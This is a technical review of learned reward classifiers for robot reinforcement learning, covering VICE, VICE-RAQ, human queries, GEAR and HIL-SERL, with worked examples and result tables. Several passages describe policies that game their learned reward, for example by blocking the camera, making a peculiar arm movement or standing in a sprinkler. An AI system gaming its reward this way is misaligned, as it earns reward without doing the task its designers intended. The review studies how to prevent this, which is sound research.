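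Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in five test environments, none of them a robot arm and only one with a learned reward. In a tomato-watering simulation, the hand-written reward function also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and optimizing the flawed reward lowered this to 2.35. Adding a $\chi^2$-based penalty for departing from the base policy raised it to 9.17. Such a penalty needs a base policy worth staying close to. A robot that learns from scratch does not have one, so its classifier has to change along with its policy.

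### Success as an event

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method usually called VICE. It treats success as an event $e_t$ that either happens or doesn't at each time step, with probability $p_t = p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t)$. The designer chooses when the event should happen, and Fu and colleagues call each such choice a query.

The ALL query is for tasks where the event should happen at every time step, such as balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing. The reward at each step is $\log p_t$, as in the plain method. The AT query is for tasks where the event should happen at one chosen moment, such as the end of the episode, and the reward $\log p_t$ applies only at that step. The ANY query is for tasks where the event should happen at least once, which is closest to what people usually mean by finishing a task.

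Two made-up three-step episodes show the difference. In the first, the arm holds the mug at the edge of the coaster, and the success probability is 0.5 at every step. In the second, the arm takes a detour and then places the mug properly, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Query | Probability that the episode satisfies it | Holding at the edge | Detour, then placing |
|---|---|---|---|
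| ALL | $p_1 p_2 p_3$ | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| AT the last step | $p_3$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| ANY | $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)$ | 0.875 | 0.919 |

Under ALL, the policy should stay at the edge, because each early step far from the goal costs a lot. Under AT and ANY, it should place the mug. For ANY, the program computes the score backwards from the end of the episode,

$$\hat Q_t = \log\big(p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{\hat Q_{t+1}}\big),$$

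so a later step counts only to the extent that the event has not already happened.

Fu and colleagues first compared the ANY and ALL queries using hand-written probabilities, on a task where a simulated arm had to throw a block to a target. The block's average distance from the target over the episode was nearly the same under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but its smallest distance was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. That difference is in the expected direction, but it could be luck, given five trials and a spread of about 0.2 in both smallest distances. In their other test, with a simulated running robot, the reported smallest distance under ALL is 2.01 and the average is 1.33. These figures are hard to use because a minimum can't be larger than an average over the same runs.

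The choice of query also affects how easily a policy can exploit the classifier. Under ANY, a single frame wrongly scored 0.99 raises the whole episode's score to at least 0.99, whereas under ALL the policy has to keep the error going, for example by leaving the arm in front of the camera. A designer who picks ANY because it describes the task better therefore relies more on the classifier making no isolated errors.

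The query also determines which examples people have to supply. If the event is supposed to happen at every step, people must supply full demonstrations, because the examples have to cover every step. Inverse reinforcement learning is this special case. For an AT or ANY query, examples of the moment of success are enough.

### Training the classifier and the policy in turn

VICE learns the event probability from success examples and from the policy's own behaviour. Its classifier is a discriminator of the form

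$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network whose output stands for the log-probability of success, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability density with which the current policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. Guided cost learning has the same structure, except that it scores whole trajectories.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy and records the states and actions.
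2. The program trains $D$ to output 1 for the success examples and 0 for the policy's records.
3. The program improves the policy on the updated reward, using the chosen query.

The policy's records in step 2 are adversarial negatives. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, notes that using them also removes the need to collect failure images beforehand.

In the coaster example, a policy that blocks the camera fills the records with frames that have 100 hidden pixels and are labelled as failures. The function $g(x)$ can't fit these frames because it only rises with $x$. The network has to use another feature, such as the colour of the mug, and once it does, blocking the camera no longer earns a high reward.

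The reward in step 3 is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The $-\log\pi$ term is a bonus for varied behaviour. Suppose $e^f = 0.8$ for some action and the policy picks it with density 0.2. Then $D = 0.8$ and the reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the policy's density for that action rises to 0.8 while $f$ stays the same, $D$ drops to 0.5 and the reward to 0.

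With images, a powerful network can separate the two sets so sharply that the reward is nearly flat everywhere except at the goal. *REBOOT* (2023), which trained a robot hand with an adapted version of VICE, found two remedies essential. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and a gradient penalty discourages sudden changes in the network's output. Both made the reward rise more gradually toward success, which helps the policy.

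### Tests against a fixed classifier

In three simulated tasks, Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier that they trained once, using success states and an equal number of states from a random policy. They also compared it with the simulator's true sparse reward. In the first task, the learner used overhead images to steer a point through a maze to a goal, with 1,000 success states as examples. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 m away, with 500 examples. In the third, a seven-jointed arm had to push a cylinder to a target, using camera images and joint readings, with 10,000 examples. The table gives the mean final distance to the goal over five runs, with the spread in brackets.

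| Task and query | VICE | Fixed classifier | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | 1.01 (1.55) |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |

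VICE clearly outperformed the fixed classifier on the ant and pusher tasks. With the fixed classifier and the ANY query, the ant finished an average of 3.93 m from the goal, farther than it started. In the maze, the two methods differed by less than the spread between runs, and training on the true reward worked better than either.

VICE also did better than the true sparse reward on the pusher task, and probably on the ant task, where the runs varied a lot. This is likely because the learned reward is dense. On the pusher task, VICE did about as well as a dense reward that Fu and colleagues wrote by hand using the cylinder's exact position, which a real robot usually wouldn't have.

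The results are weaker evidence about exploitation. Final distance can't be used to tell whether a policy found false positives or got too little guidance. For the pusher, the fixed classifier gave a final distance of 0.25 with hardly any variation, as one would expect if the arm never moved the cylinder. Random behaviour is also a poor source of negatives because it rarely comes near the goal, so a fixed classifier trained on near misses would have been a stronger baseline.

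VICE as published was also far too slow for hardware. The pusher run used 1,000 rounds of 10,000 samples. If each sample is one time step, the run would take about 100 days at the pace of the mug experiment. Singh and colleagues say VICE usually needs around 50,000 success examples when it works from images. They later adapted it to reuse stored attempts, which made real-robot training practical.

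### When real successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as a failure. Nearly all of these labels are correct at the start, when the policy almost always fails. But once the arm can put the mug on the coaster, pictures of a mug on a coaster enter the training set labeled as failures, alongside near-identical pictures labeled as successes.

For a standard discriminator, which has no $\pi$ in its formula, the effect is easy to calculate. If a state makes up a share $P$ of the success examples and a share $Q$ of the policy's records, and both sets carry equal weight, the ideal output is

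$$D^* = \frac{P}{P+Q},$$

a formula that Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, also use. Suppose one particular view of the mug on the coaster makes up 2% of the success examples. While the policy never produces that view, its ideal score is 1. When it makes up 0.5% of the policy's records, the score is 0.02/0.025 = 0.8. When it makes up 2% of both sets, the score is 0.5, and at 6% of the policy's records it is 0.25. The mug is equally well placed in all four cases.

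The score of 0.5 minimizes the loss when an image appears equally often in both sets. With 20 copies in each set, for example, an output of 0.5 gives a total loss of 27.7 for these copies, while an output of 0.9 gives 48.2.

A perfect classifier would still give a score of 0 to states that never occur among the success examples, so it would keep ranking successes above ordinary failures. But real networks make mistakes, and a false positive can now score higher than a real success. For example, a false positive that the policy has seldom visited might score 0.4, while a real success that the policy reaches often has fallen to 0.25.

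VICE has the same problem. The $\pi$ in its formula accounts for how often the policy picks an action in a given state, but not for how often it reaches that state. With an ideal network, $e^f$ equals how frequent a state-action pair is among the success examples, divided by how often the policy visits that state. The learned reward for a success therefore falls as the policy succeeds more often. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation ignores changes in which states the policy visits.

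Xu and Denil also found that the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning can memorize particular recordings instead of learning what success looks like. This method trains the discriminator to tell an expert's recorded behaviour from the policy's and uses its output as a reward. When the policy starts to succeed, the discriminator can separate the two only by details unrelated to the task. On the simulated lifting task, it continued to classify the demonstrations it had trained on as the expert's, but as the policy improved, it increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert.

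The harm from having successes among the negatives seems to depend on how often the policy already succeeds. When Tsao and colleagues deliberately added successful episodes to the negatives in a simulated can-moving task, the policy learned more slowly the more they added. But on that task and one other, adversarial imitation learning did about as well as their own method, which keeps successes out of the negatives. They suggest this is because the policy started with no successes, so both methods trained on similar data. When they started with policies that could already do simulated kitchen tasks some of the time, a version that labelled all new attempts as failures did worse than their method.

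### Treating the policy's attempts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil argue that the policy's records should be treated as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, rather than all as failures. Given the fraction $\eta$ of successes in the mixture, one can work out the loss on the failures without identifying any of them.

Let $R^1(A)$ be a classifier's average loss on a set $A$ when every item in it has the label "success", and $R^0(A)$ its average loss when every item has the label "failure". The unlabelled set $U$ consists of successes, which should resemble the known successes $S$, and of failures $F$. Therefore

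$$R^0(U) = \eta R^0(S) + (1-\eta) R^0(F).$$

Rearranging gives the failures' contribution, $(1-\eta)R^0(F) = R^0(U) - \eta R^0(S)$, in terms of the two sets that are available. The full loss is

$$\eta R^1(S) + \max\big(-\beta,\; R^0(U) - \eta R^0(S)\big),$$

where $\beta \ge 0$ is a small tolerance. The true loss on the failures can't be negative, but a large network can push the estimate below zero by memorizing the examples. When the estimate falls below $-\beta$, the program takes a step that raises it again.

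With this loss, the ideal output for a state is $\eta P/Q$, provided that is at most 1. Suppose half of the policy's frames are successes. The view of the mug that makes up 2% of the success examples then makes up 1% of the policy's frames. A standard discriminator would output 0.02/0.03 ≈ 0.67 for this view. With $\eta = 0.5$, the corrected discriminator outputs 0.5 × 0.02/0.01 = 1, the correct value for a success.

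The correction depends on the right value of $\eta$, which is unknown and rises as the policy improves. If the policy later succeeds in every frame, the view makes up 2% of both sets, and with $\eta$ still at 0.5 the score returns to 0.5. Xu and Denil kept $\eta$ fixed and chose its value by trial. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classified everything as failure when $\eta$ was low and as success when it was high.

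They report learning curves averaged over five simulated runs. On the walking task, the correction made no difference to adversarial imitation, because every version came close to the expert. On lifting, the corrected version learned much faster than the standard one and nearly reached the expert's level. On stacking, it did much better than the standard version but fell short of the expert. In the later conference version of the paper, Xu and Denil concede that performance on the arm tasks still tends to level off and then decline. They suspect the fixed $\eta$, among other things, and the calculation above is consistent with that.

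They also used the correction against the camera tricks described earlier. They trained a second network with the same loss to classify whether a state resembles those for which the reward model had correct labels, and they set the reward to zero when it doesn't. With this filter, the predicted reward fell as soon as the gripper left the camera's view, and lifting policies did about as well as those trained on the true reward.

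Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*. They trained simulated arms entirely from stored episodes, 8,000 per task, with a reward learned from at most a few hundred demonstrations. On a sliding task, the average return was 173 without the correction, 214 with it, and 312 with the true reward. On a banana-stacking task, the figures were 232, 257 and 300. The correction closed roughly a third of the gap to the true reward, though each figure comes from only three runs. Stored episodes are also an easy case for the correction, because the fraction of successes among them never changes.

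Tsao and colleagues avoid estimating $\eta$ by adding successful episodes to the positive examples and using only failed ones as negatives. The discriminator then keeps improving as the policy succeeds more often, but the method requires a success or failure label for each attempt, which a person provided in their real-robot experiments.

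## Asking a person about the states the classifier likes best

VICE needs no failure images, but it needs far more success images than a person can comfortably supply. Singh and colleagues needed only about 80 because they also asked a person occasional questions during training. For each question, the person sees one camera image from the robot's recent attempts and says whether it shows the task done. Between 25 and 75 answers were enough for each task.

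### Which image to show

With so few questions, the choice of image matters. At fixed intervals, the program shows the person an image of the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last question. Singh and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with active goal queries, or RAQ.

The more common choice in machine learning is uncertainty sampling, in which a person labels the example whose predicted label is least certain. For a success classifier, this is a state with a score near 0.5. The introduction to the mug paper describes the queries in terms of uncertainty, but the algorithm picks the state with the highest score. Five invented states from the mug task show how the two rules differ.

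| What the image shows | Score | Reward (log of score) | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in front of the camera | 0.97 | −0.03 | failure |
| Mug on the coaster | 0.88 | −0.13 | success |
| Mug overlapping the coaster's edge | 0.52 | −0.65 | failure |
| Mug on its side | 0.30 | −1.20 | failure |
| Mug where it started | 0.04 | −3.22 | failure |

With uncertainty sampling, a person labels the state where the mug is at the coaster's edge. Suppose the label lowers that state's score from 0.52 to 0.05. The classifier is now more accurate, but blocking the camera still gets the highest reward, so the policy will still learn to do it. With the highest-score rule, the person labels the blocked-camera state instead. If that state's score falls to 0.05, the mug on the coaster now gets the highest reward, so a single label has changed what the policy learns.

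Singh's (2019) blog post about the project, *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned a peculiar arm movement that raised the classifier's output to 1.0 without solving the task. Because an output of 1.0 means maximum certainty, uncertainty sampling would have skipped the states that needed a label.

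Asking only about the highest-scoring states will rarely reveal a false negative, such as a well-placed mug that scores 0.2. It also leaves out states the robot hasn't reached.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) compares several query rules. Its method, ReQueST, learns a model of the environment and uses it to generate four kinds of trajectories for a person to label: those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, those on which several reward models disagree most, and those least like anything already labelled. The tests used simulated users and covered handwritten digits, a two-dimensional navigation task and a car-racing game.

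In the navigation task, the first states the user was asked to label, those with the highest predicted reward, were in a corner beyond the goal. The demonstrations had ended at the goal, and the reward model had extrapolated, predicting even higher reward further in the same direction. The user's labels corrected this error before any policy could exploit it, so querying the highest-reward states does find false positives.

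However, when Reddy and colleagues removed one kind of query at a time, removing the uncertainty queries hurt results in the navigation task, but removing the highest-reward queries did not. In the racing game, the lowest-reward queries mattered most, because they supplied examples of driving off the road. The three remaining kinds may have caught the same false positives as the one removed, so these tests don't compare the rules for choosing queries directly. They do suggest that the best rule depends on which labels are missing.

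One of their baselines, which is close to the rule of Singh and colleagues, queried a person only about states that a reward-maximizing policy reached in the training environment. In the navigation task, that policy started near the goal and was unlikely to visit a trap on the far side. When agents trained this way were tested from the far side, they never succeeded and ended up in the trap 75% of the time.

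### Running VICE on stored attempts

Singh and colleagues switched VICE to soft actor-critic to make it fast enough for a real arm. Soft actor-critic is off-policy, so it can learn from attempts made by earlier versions of the policy.

Soft actor-critic trains two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. For each stored record of a state, an action and the next state $s'$, training moves the critic's estimate toward

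$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\big],$$

where $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy and $\alpha$ sets the size of a bonus for varied behaviour. The actor then shifts toward actions that the critic rates highly. Nothing in this target depends on which policy produced the record, so old attempts remain usable.

The reward $r$ comes from the classifier, so the program can rescore old records with the latest classifier. If blocking the camera earned a high reward in the first ten minutes but the classifier has since improved, those old frames no longer train the policy to block the camera.

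Off-policy VICE also trains the classifier differently, drawing negatives from the whole replay buffer instead of the latest attempts. VICE's discriminator compares its score with $\pi(a \mid s)$, the policy's probability density for an action in a given state. The success images have no actions attached, so the program samples an action from the current policy for each one.

Taking negatives from the buffer keeps frames from an old exploit in the training set after the policy has abandoned it, so the classifier is less likely to forget them. It also dilutes the real successes that VICE mislabels as failures. Suppose the mug is on the coaster in 20% of the last 600 frames but in none of the 5,400 before, so successes make up 2% of the buffer. Suppose also that these successes all show the same view, which makes up 10% of the success images. An ordinary discriminator's ideal score for that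 view is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.83. With negatives from the last 600 frames alone, it would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.33.

Using the buffer loses some mathematical accuracy, because the $\pi$ in the formula refers to the current policy, while the buffer mixes the behaviour of many earlier ones.

### The combined algorithm

VICE-RAQ adds the questions to off-policy VICE. After a person has supplied the success images, training repeats these steps:

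1. The robot acts with the current policy, and the program stores each image and action in the replay buffer.
2. The program trains the classifier to separate a batch of success images, with sampled actions, from a batch of the buffer's contents.
3. Soft actor-critic updates the policy and the critic, using the classifier's score as the reward.
4. At fixed intervals, the program shows the person the highest-scoring image since the last question. If the answer is yes, the image joins the success examples.

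A "no" changes nothing in step 4, because the image is already in the buffer and counts as a failure. In plain RAQ, without VICE, a "no" supplies a missing negative and removes a false positive. In VICE-RAQ, the adversarial negatives already do this, so the questions serve to find new successes. Asking about the highest-scoring image still makes sense, but now because that image is the most likely to be a real success.

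A single "yes" carries a lot of weight. With 80 images to start with, the new one makes up 1/81 of the success examples, while its copy in a buffer of 6,200 frames makes up 1/6,200 of the negatives. If both batches are the same size, an ordinary discriminator's ideal score for the image is

$$\frac{1/81}{1/81 + 1/6200} \approx 0.99.$$

The person's label therefore overrides the automatic one. A mistaken "yes" also overrides it, creating a false positive that the policy can pursue. The adversarial negatives counteract this only later. If the policy filled 10% of the buffer with near-copies of that image, the ideal score would fall to about 0.11.

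### Why the score has to be smooth

An overly sharp classifier gives the policy too little guidance. Suppose it outputs 0.001 when the mug is 20, 15, 10 or 5 cm from the coaster and 0.999 when the mug is on it. The logarithmic reward is then −6.9 at all four distances and almost 0 on the coaster. Pushing the mug closer doesn't raise the reward until the mug reaches the coaster, so the reward is effectively sparse. If the classifier instead outputs 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.95 at the same five positions, the reward rises from −3.0 through −2.1, −1.3 and −0.7 to −0.05, so it increases with each step toward the coaster.

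Singh and colleagues smooth the classifier with mixup, as REBOOT later did. Each blended example is a weighted average of two others:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

$x_i$ and $x_j$ are two images, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda = 0.7$ and only the first image is a success, the blend gets the label 0.7. An output of 0.7 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.61, while a confident output of 0.99 gives 1.39, so the network can no longer minimize its loss by jumping from 0 to 1 somewhere between the two images.

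The blended image shows two faint mugs, one on the coaster and one off it, rather than a single mug halfway there, so mixup gives the network no direct information about distance. It only discourages abrupt changes in the output, and it has to be checked on the robot whether the intermediate scores follow real progress. Singh writes that the probabilities VICE learned correlated strongly with actual success. Smoothing also gives a near miss a good part of the reward, which matters in tasks where an almost finished result is useless.

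### Three tasks on a Sawyer arm

Singh and colleagues began with simulated tasks in which an arm pushed an object, opened a door or picked something up, with five training runs for each method. Their released code can run VICE without questions, questions without VICE, both together, or a fixed classifier. The sample command for the door task supplies only 10 success images and sets the query frequency to 10 over 300 rounds of training. If that means one question every ten rounds, a run involves 30 questions.

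On the real Sawyer arm, they trained policies to push the mug, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles and put a book on a shelf. Each success rate in the table comes from ten trials. The first labelled share is based only on the pushing run's 6,200 steps, and the other two assume that the cloth and book runs went at the same pace.

| | Pushing | Draping | Bookshelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images at the start | 80 | 80 | 80 |
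| Questions answered | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | about 90 min | about 4 h | about 3 h |
| Average time between questions | 3.6 min | 4.8 min | 2.4 min |
| Share of states labelled | 0.4% | about 0.3% | about 0.6% |
| Success with fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success with VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Labelling takes little time. At five seconds per answer, the 75 questions for the bookshelf would take a little over six minutes, spread over three hours. But someone has to be available for the whole session, and arranging the success images also takes time.

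The gap between 0% and 100% reflects two changes, since VICE-RAQ adds both adversarial negatives and questions. Because a "no" answer has no effect in the combined algorithm, the adversarial negatives probably do most to prevent exploitation. The questions make 80 images sufficient.

A 100% success rate over ten trials is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The trials also test only the finished policy, not whether a second training run with a different random start would have worked as well. The real-robot figures appear to come from one run per method and task, and reinforcement learning results vary from run to run, as they did for the simulated ant in the original VICE tests. The practice has hardly changed since. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on rewards from a video-language model, typically evaluates its real-world policies on ten episodes and uses a single training run,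 compared with three in simulation.

All the mug, cloth and book results also come from one lab. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues, 2019) provides some support from different hardware. It used VICE as a comparison on a nine-joint robot hand that had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. With 20 success images, VICE did about as well as training on a manually shaped reward that used the valve's true angle. But Hartikainen and Levine worked on both papers, so this isn't an independent replication.

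### What a person can tell from one picture

The three Sawyer tasks suit the method because a person can judge success mostly from a still image, such as by seeing that a mug is on a coaster or a book is in a slot. The image's resolution limits how precise that judgment can be. If 84 pixels cover 60 cm of table, each pixel covers about 7 mm, so a person looking at the policy's own input could confirm that the mug is within 3 cm of its goal but not within 3 mm.

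Other properties can't be seen in a still image, such as whether the gripper holds an object firmly or the object is about to slip. A still image also doesn't show earlier events, such as the arm knocking over another cup outside the frame. The SOLE-R1 evaluation counts an attempt as a success if the condition holds at any moment, so briefly lifting an object is enough. A person can judge that from one image, but needs to see what happens next to judge whether the object stays lifted.

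Assembly is harder still. *PAKT* lists incomplete insertion, uneven seating and contact with the wrong memory slot as states that look much like success. In its setup, the person labeling the images also operates the robot remotely, and holds down a button for as long as the task is complete. The operator knows from the preceding movement whether the part went in, whereas someone looking at a single frame would have to guess.

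If the camera is blocked, the person may not be able to tell whether the state is a success. When the only options are "yes" and "no", "no" is the safer answer, and in VICE-RAQ a wrong "no" loses only one possible new example.

### Comparing states instead of judging them

Until the robot first succeeds, the answer to every yes-or-no question is "no", and VICE-RAQ learns nothing from it. Hartikainen and colleagues avoid this by showing the person the final states of several recent episodes and asking which is closest to the goal. Even if the valve has turned only 20 degrees further than before, the robot can still learn from the choice which way to turn it. Choosing one of five images also conveys up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes or no.

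Their reward doesn't come from a success classifier. A network $d(s_i,s_j)$ learns to predict how many steps the robot takes to get from one state to another, by minimizing

$$\tfrac12\big[d(s_i,s_j) - (j-i)\big]^2$$

over pairs of states from the same episode. The reward is then $-d(s,g)$, where $g$ is the state the person picked most recently. The robot's own attempts teach the network which states are close together, and the person only supplies the target.

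The hand learned to turn the valve from camera images in eight hours, and a person made ten choices, all in the first four hours. Hartikainen and colleagues found that the method performed about as well as VICE, and the person only had to press a button instead of arranging and photographing scenes. However, the target is always a single image, so a distance to an image of a shelved book favours the slot shown, even though a success classifier could accept any free slot.

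In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023) moved the questions to a website. Their system, GEAR, shows people two states and asks which is closer to the goal. The annotators need no training, and the robot carries on while it waits for answers. One real-robot run used 453 answers from 40 people over eight hours, and another used 200 answers from 22 people in one hour. The runs received about one to three answers a minute, compared with one every few minutes on the Sawyer, but each person gave only around ten on average.

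GEAR uses these answers to learn a distance $d$ to the goal. If two states have distances 1 and 3, the model gives a probability of $e^{-1}/(e^{-1}+e^{-3}) \approx 0.88$ that a person picks the first, which allows for some wrong answers. GEAR uses the distance to select an intermediate state for the robot to aim at, not as a reward, and a second model rules out states that the policy probably can't reach from where it is. The policy learns only from where its actions led. After each attempt, the program treats the state the robot reached as if it had been the goal.

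This makes errors in the human-trained score less harmful. If the score wrongly rates a state with a blocked camera as close to the goal, the robot may waste time reaching that state and exploring around it. It also gets better at reaching it, but no reward marks the state as success.

### Changing when to ask, what to ask and whom

Work from 2025 and 2026 has reconsidered several parts of the question-and-answer scheme, though much of the testing has been in simulation. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the fixed timetable. It penalizes each request for feedback and aims to ask only when learning stalls or gets worse. This could save a person's time, but it is risky if the learned reward is used to measure progress. A policy that has just discovered a false positive will appear to be improving quickly, so the program would stop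 asking just when it needs correction. Singh and colleagues' rule would ask about that state at the next interval.

Later work has also focused more on wrong answers. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) tested reward learning from comparisons in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers were false. Its method and the baseline performed about equally well with no false answers. As the share of false answers rose, the baseline got much worse, while the new method got only slightly worse. VICE-RAQ has no comparable protection against a mistaken "yes".

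*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) examines what the person should pay attention to. A demonstration may teach some features of a task well and others badly. For instance, it may show where a mug should go but not how upright it should stay. The method uses the teaching data to identify which features are uncertain, targets its comparisons at those features and explains to the person what to look for. In simulation, it beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the recovered reward significantly, and they worked better together. Such explanations could help a person judge a cluttered image, but they can't supply information the camera didn't capture.

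*SPEAR* (2026) makes a larger change by replacing the person with a vision-language model, which accepts images and text. The model compares pairs of images and can abstain when it can't tell them apart. It is given 40 comparisons every 10,000 steps, so a run of 500,000 steps would need 2,000, far more than a person would want to answer by hand. All six test tasks were simulated, so the results don't show how often such a model would be wrong about real camera images.

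In real-robot training, people still often judge every episode. *USER* (2026), a software system for real-world training, lets operators enter 1 for success and 0 for failure. It can also replace the operators with a binary classifier built on a pretrained image network, which did about as well as human rewards on a peg-insertion task. Lee and colleagues' general-purpose reward model came closer to human rewards than an earlier model had, but did not match them.

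*Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) reports that its learned success reward could replace an operator's key presses on three tasks with a Franka arm: closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube. People still intervened in the robot's movements during training, but less and less often. The RoboReward model of Lee and colleagues, tested for comparison, did not reliably distinguish near-successes from successes. With that model, interventions stayed frequent and the success rate didn't improve consistently.

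PAKT deals with near-successes before training begins. Its operators record about 3,000 failure images and 1,500 success images per task, deliberately including near misses, and the classifier stays fixed after that. Labelling is quick because operators hold down a button to label every frame recorded during the press. Nobody has to answer questions during training, but the operators have to predict the mistakes a policy will make, which Singh and colleagues tried to make unnecessary.

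## Task-specific classifiers with human correction: HIL-SERL

PAKT's operators label frames in advance and train a classifier on them once, following an earlier method called HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning). In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to teach one or two robot arms tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard, an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. The reward comes from a fixed classifier without adversarial negatives or questions, the kind that failed in every real-robot trial for Singh and colleagues. Unlike in those trials, people demonstrate the task first and then take control of the arm when the policy goes wrong.

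SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, used demonstrations but no human takeovers. Luo and colleagues describe its tasks as simpler and shorter, and none needed two arms working together. HIL-SERL also requires people to collect failure images, which adversarial negatives had made unnecessary, but this takes only a few minutes.

### Five minutes of labelled frames

The operators first choose the cameras. Wrist cameras move with the gripper, and fixed side cameras help where the wrist view doesn't show enough. A program crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128 by 128 pixels.

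An operator then drives the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving the arm in three dimensions, and clicks its button when the task is complete. The frames recorded at those moments are labeled 1 and all others 0. A typical set has 200 success frames and 1,000 failure frames from about ten attempts of ten seconds each, and takes around five minutes to collect.

Each task has its own classifier, made of ResNet-10, a small image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs, and two further layers. It is trained for only 100 iterations. If it produces false positives or false negatives, the operators may record more examples of those cases. According to *franka walkthrough*, a guide to running the recipe on a Franka arm, the classifier determines when a demonstration has succeeded, and the operator may notice false positives while recording.

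Luo and colleagues report that the classifiers generally reach an accuracy above 95%. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the test frames also contain five failures for every success, a classifier that always answers "failure" is right 83% of the time. An error rate of 5% could then mean that the classifier accepts 6% of the failures, or that it misses 30% of the successes. The first would be much worse for the policy, and the paper doesn't break the errors down. (The accuracy is also per frame, and in most tasks an attempt can last 100 to 200 frames.)

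### Demonstrations, robot data and takeovers

Next, the operators record 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer, and the robot's own attempts go into a second buffer. The learning algorithm, RLPD, is a version of soft actor-critic that uses earlier data, and it draws half of every batch from each buffer. If 20 demonstrations supply 2,000 frames and the robot has collected 32,000, each demonstration frame is sampled 16 times as often as each robot frame.

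The classifier supplies a sparse reward, and grasping tasks add a small penalty for opening or closing the gripper. Half of each batch comes from demonstrations, so the critic trains on successful attempts from the first update, even if the robot has not yet succeeded on its own.

During training, a person watches the robot and can take over with the SpaceMouse at any moment, for example when the policy is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from. The person's actions go into both buffers, while the policy's steps before and after the takeover go only into the robot's buffer. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the policy improves. According to the HIL-SERL project page, the early takeovers are meant to show the policy how to solve the task from various states and to prevent undesirable behaviour.

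However, Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success. These make the critic overestimate values, particularly early in training, and can make training unstable. They don't explain why this happens, but the way the critic learns suggests a reason. Suppose the policy jams a memory stick against the edge of its slot, and the person takes over and inserts it 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, the person's first action is worth $0.97^{40} \approx 0.30$. If the policy would do the same only once in 20 attempts, its own action in that state is worth about 0.015.

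The buffers contain plenty of data on what the person did after the stick jammed, but little on what the policy would have done. The critic has to extrapolate from the person's actions to the policy's, and its estimate could be as much as 20 times too high. Training then does little to discourage the policy from jamming the stick. But if the correction is short, the policy has to finish the attempt itself, which supplies the missing data. The classifier is correct in this example because the stick is in the slot, even though the person put it there.

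The advice may be hard to follow when the policy can do almost nothing. Luo and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that they began with long, sparse interventions and moved to shorter ones as the policy improved. Presumably the danger is in continuing to use long ones.

### Results on twelve tasks

The table combines the main results with the classifier details from the supplement. Each success rate comes from 100 trials.

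| Task | Classifier's cameras | Classifier accuracy | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (RAM) insertion | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Solid-state drive assembly | 2 wrist, 1 side | 95% | 1 h | 79% | 100% |
| USB grasping and insertion | 1 side | 96% | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Cable clipping | 2 wrist | 97% | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% |
| IKEA side panel 1 | 2 side | 97% | 2 h | 77% | 100% |
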